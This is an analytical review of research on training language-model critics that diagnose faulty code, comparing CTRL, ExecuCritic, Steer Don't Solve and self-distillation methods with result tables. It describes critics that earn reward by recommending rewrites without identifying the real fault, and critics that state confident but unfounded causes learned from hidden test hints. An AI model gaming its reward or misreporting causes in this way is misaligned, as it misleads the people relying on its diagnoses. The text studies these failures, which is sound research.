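Fine-tuning raised the shares of repaired and broken programs by 1.2 points each, so pass@1 was the same as with the untrained critic. Only 7.88% of the programs were correct to begin with, and the fine-tuned critic's advice broke 38% of those. After reinforcement learning, this fell to 11%.

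The verdicts show the opposite pattern. Their F1 score, averaged over passing and failing programs, rose from 61.2 to 68.6 with fine-tuning, but only to 69.1 with reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues explain that the hints gave the critic reliable information about which programs were correct. Every label therefore ended with a correct verdict, and the critic saw thousands of examples of the same one-word decision. The diagnosis, by contrast, differs for each program, the critic no longer has the evidence behind it, and nobody had tested whether it was useful.

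The paper reports verdict scores for the fine-tuned critic of 95.5 on passing programs and 41.3 on failing ones. These scores are impossible if only about 8% of the programs pass, as in the table above, so the two columns may be swapped. If they are, the critic was poor at recognising correct programs, which would help to explain why its advice broke so many.

Reinforcement learning brought the critic to 11.76%, the same score that an untrained critic reached by reading the test output. For code that already has good tests, running them would have been as effective as training the critic, but the trained critic also works without tests. CodeContests has 165 test problems, so the rise from 7.88% to 11.76% is only about six problems, although Xie and colleagues averaged the results over five runs.

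The critic also remained useful over repeated rounds of critique and revision. After five rounds, pass@1 was 16.24% and 0.85% of programs were broken, compared with 9.21% and 2.42% for the untrained critic.

### Learning to ask for a rewrite

Xie and colleagues measured how similar the revised programs were to the originals on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.48 with the untrained critic and 0.31 with the trained one, so the trained critic led to larger rewrites. They see this as a strength, because some programs need a new structure. But a critic can earn the reward by describing a better algorithm without finding the fault in the old one.

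One of their sample critiques does something close to this. The problem is to count the substrings of a string of zeros and ones that contain at most `k` zeros or at most `k` ones. The program correctly counts the substrings that meet each condition and adds the two totals, so it counts those that meet both conditions twice. Subtracting the overlap once would fix it. The critique mentions the overlap, but it also claims that the program fails to consider every possible substring, which is false. It then recommends checking each substring with nested loops, which gives correct answers but is slower.

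The training may lead to slower programs more generally. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of solutions revised with the trained critic's advice timed out, compared with 10.5% of first attempts and 8.9% of solutions revised with GPT-4o's critiques. Xie and colleagues attribute the timeouts to more comprehensive solutions. Pass@1 still rose from 30.5% to 33.2%.

They also tested the critic with GPT-4o as the fixer. A critic that had learned to identify true causes should help a new fixer too.

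| Critic | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 32.3% | 77.7% |
| Untrained Qwen | 20.2% | 35.4% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o itself | 21.0% | 34.8% | 77.4% |
| Trained Qwen | 23.0% | 33.4% | 77.8% |

The critic's training carried over to GPT-4o on CodeContests, where five rounds raised its score to 25.5%. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o did better with the untrained critic. Judging by the scores, that test set has 112 problems, so the gap is about two problems and could be due to chance. Xie and colleagues do not report having people check whether the critiques named the right causes.

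### The hindsight problem

A model that sees the test result while writing a critique can mention facts that the critic will not have later. This hindsight problem arises in step 4 of CTRL, when the researchers remove the hints.

For the wrong result in `mean_of_top`, the hint would contain the input `[1, 5, 9]`, the expected 7.0 and the actual 3.0. A label that attributes the error to the ascending sort is safe to train on, because a critic can find that fault by reading the code. For the crash, the hint would be that `sorted()` failed to compare `None` with a number, and the label might be "The list contains `None`, so the sort fails." Nothing in `mean_of_top` shows that the list contains `None`, so a critic that sees only this function can't infer it. Fine-tuning trains the critic to write the sentence anyway.

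Let z be the problem and program, h the hint and c the critique. With enough data, fine-tuning brings the critic towards

Q(c | z) = Σₕ P(h | z) Q(c | z, h)

The left side is the probability that the critic writes c without a hint. The right side is the probability of c given each possible hint, weighted by how often that hint occurs with such a program. In effect, the critic samples a test result and writes a critique that fits it. If three in ten similar functions crashed on `None` in the training data, about three in ten of its critiques will attribute the failure to `None`, whether or not the function under review ever receives `None`. The critiques will be worded confidently because the model that wrote the labels was given the result.

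The filter in CTRL removes phrases such as "as the hint shows", but a fact copied from the hint can get through. Reinforcement learning should reduce the problem, because the critic then writes from its own input and a wrong guess can lower its reward. But a harmless guess does not lower the reward. For example, advice to skip any `None` will not make a test fail if the list never contains one.

Hu and Chong's method may have a similar weakness. GPT-5.5 could compare a failed run with a successful one to find a step that the failed run had skipped, but the critic has to recognise the importance of that step from a single run.

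Giving a critic the correct answer doesn't guarantee a correct label either. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025) describes critics that had the answer to a question but sometimes still argued from their own mistaken understanding. To counter this, the critic had to restate the correct answer and say whether the first response was right before explaining why.

Hidden information does not always leak into what a model writes. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) measures how often a trained model's output reveals facts that only its teacher was given. On TauBench, a set of tool-use tasks for agents, this rate did not rise during training. Researchers could measure leakage in critiques by counting how often a critique mentions inputs or values that were not available to the critic. Nobody appears to have published such a count.

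### Has anyone checked the text?

Two methods from 2024 trained models on explanations of faulty code and used tests to decide what was good. LeDex, by Jiang, Li and colleagues, collected explanations paired with revised programs and used tests to separate successes from failures. It trained the model on the successful pairs, then used reinforcement learning with rewards for both the explanation and the revised code. People judged the resulting explanations more useful for understanding bugs, but this does not show that the explanations were true.

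Coffee-Gym, by Chae, Kwon and colleagues, combined programmers' successive edits to their code with model-written feedback. Like the later CTRL, it scored feedback by whether the revised program passed its tests. This score does not directly measure whether the feedback correctly identified the cause of the failure.

*ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) checks one part of the diagnosis, the type of failure. It trains a programmer model and a critic together on the same programs. The critic learns to predict whether each program passes, to score passing programs above failing ones, and to name the type of failure: syntax, import or API, type, assertion, timeout, runtime exception or unknown. Software extracts the correct type from the record of the run.

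The critic's scores also help to train the programmer model, but only as far as they agree with the tests:

Ã = A + αρS

A is the advantage from the test results, S is the critic's standardised score for the program, and α is a fixed weight. The correlation ρ measures how well the critic's ranking of the eight programs in a group matches their results. If the ranking is no better than chance, ρ is near zero and the critic has little influence. This protects the programmer model from bad scores, but the formula does not use the text of the critique.

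On six programming benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 48.3% with this method and 44.9% with reinforcement learning from tests alone. Without training on failure types, it averaged 46.7%. The critic's F1 score for naming the failure type was 64.6, compared with 38.2 for an untrained critic.

But a failure type is closer to a symptom than a cause. The correct type for the 3.0 from `mean_of_top` is "assertion", meaning the result differed from the expected value. The critique that blames the sort and the one that blames the slice would both match this type.

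#### Small critics for coding agents

Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, trained critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters to advise larger coding agents while they work. Every five or ten steps, the critic reads what the agent has done, names any major error from a list of 12 kinds, and suggests a direction without writing code. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the critiques for the critics to imitate, working from the same record of the agent's steps that the small critic would receive. This largely avoids the hindsight problem, but Opus had no test results to help it get the critiques right. The researchers also kept critiques from failed tasks, reasoning that success depends more on the agent than on the critic.

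To see what the small critic had learned, a language model judged 132 critiques.

| Quality of the guidance | Claude Opus 4.6 | Small critic after imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction and specific | 67% | 29% |
| Right direction but too vague | – | 53% |
| Wrong steps | – | 18% |

The small 4-billion-parameter critic had learned to give safe but vague advice. Gandhi and colleagues then had it write ten critiques at each point, asked Claude to choose the best and worst by correctness and clarity, and trained the critic to prefer the best to the worst.

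The trained critics helped all six agents on SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3-32B went from resolving 8.8% of issues to 14.4%, and GPT-OSS-120B from 20.4% to 34.8%. The researchers tested advice every five steps and every ten, and report only the better result for each combination, so the gains may be slightly overstated. The agents are also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026.

This evidence shows that the advice was useful, but language models made the systematic judgements of whether it was correct. A narrower check counted commands the critic gave that had no basis in the agent's record. Such commands appeared in 19.3% of the 8-billion-parameter critic's outputs before training and in none after.

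The advice also concerns the agent's behaviour more than the fault in the code. In one case, a missing Python module stopped an agent from running its tests. The critic correctly blamed the failed import and told the agent to read the source code instead, but it didn't explain why the software had a bug.

Gandhi and colleagues also found that agents copy detailed advice. When Claude was the critic and could suggest specific code, more than 30% of the lines in the final patch came directly from its advice in 23 of 50 tasks. When it could give only general advice, this happened in one task. The detailed advice resolved more issues, 32 compared with 22, but part of that success came from Claude's own programming. A reward based on the revised code would also credit the critic for that programming.

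A critic can also write a test instead of an explanation. Tao and colleagues rewarded each valid test from their test-writing model according to how well it accepted correct patches and rejected incorrect ones.

### Learning from the error output directly

A model can also learn from an error message without any written critique. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) use the same model as student and teacher. The student writes a program, and the computer runs it. The teacher, which has the test output in its prompt, then processes the student's program and computes the probability of each possible next token at every point. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

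For a possible next token v, the advantage is

A(v) = log [ P(v | problem, feedback, program so far) / P(v | problem, program so far) ]

Suppose that after `sorted(scores`, the student assigns a probability of 0.9 to a closing bracket and 0.08 to a comma. Given the feedback that the function returned 3.0 instead of 7.0, the teacher assigns 0.3 to the bracket and 0.65 to the comma, because `reverse=True` could follow. The advantages are about −1.1 for the bracket and +2.1 for the comma. They therefore show where the program went wrong, which a single pass-or-fail reward for the whole program cannot do.

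On 131 LiveCodeBench problems, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with this method and to 41.2% with GRPO. The model appears to have trained on the same problems, with half of the scoring tests visible, so these results measure how well it learned those problems more than how well it would solve new ones. Another experiment, with somewhat less training, varied the teacher's input.

| Information for the teacher | Score after training |
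|---|---|
| Test output | 39.9% |
| A correct program from another of the student's attempts | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, and the failed program | 44.5% |

The test output alone did no better than GRPO, which uses only the test verdicts. Most of the improvement came from combining that output with a correct program, which the teacher has only if the student has already solved the problem. The method also depends on the model's ability to understand its mistakes. It helped larger models more, and it did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

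The teacher's extra information brings back the hindsight problem. Robert and Qader (2026) review this family of methods for mathematics in *One Symptom, Three Levers*. They warn that a teacher with too much information can lead the student to memorise shortcuts that are unavailable at test time, and they note that the student's reasoning tends to become less varied. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) reports that more complete solutions do not consistently help the student more, and recommends judging the hidden information by what it adds to the student's learning. The same test could apply to the hints behind critique labels.

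Self-distillation produces a model that writes better code, but no critique to read or check. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the written feedback and compares two ways of learning from it. A large Qwen model criticises the answers of Llama 3.1 8B during training. In one method, Llama revises its answer after reading the criticism, then learns to give successful revisions at the first attempt. In the other, Llama is rewarded for correct answers as usual and also learns to predict the criticism, so it learns to critique answers as well as solve problems.

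| Task | Before training | GRPO | Learning from revisions | Predicting the criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| MATH500, mathematics problems | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

The MATH500 figures are for models trained on one of two sets of mathematics problems. Learning from revisions worked less well when Song and colleagues replaced the criticism with just a sentence on whether the answer was correct. Predicting the criticism also made the model better at improving its answers through self-criticism.

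When Llama learns to predict criticisms, it is trained to reproduce false ones too. Learning from revisions gives little reward for a criticism that misleads the model, because the reward depends on whether the revised answer is correct. Song and colleagues did not test either method on code, where a model can often get fresh feedback by running the program.
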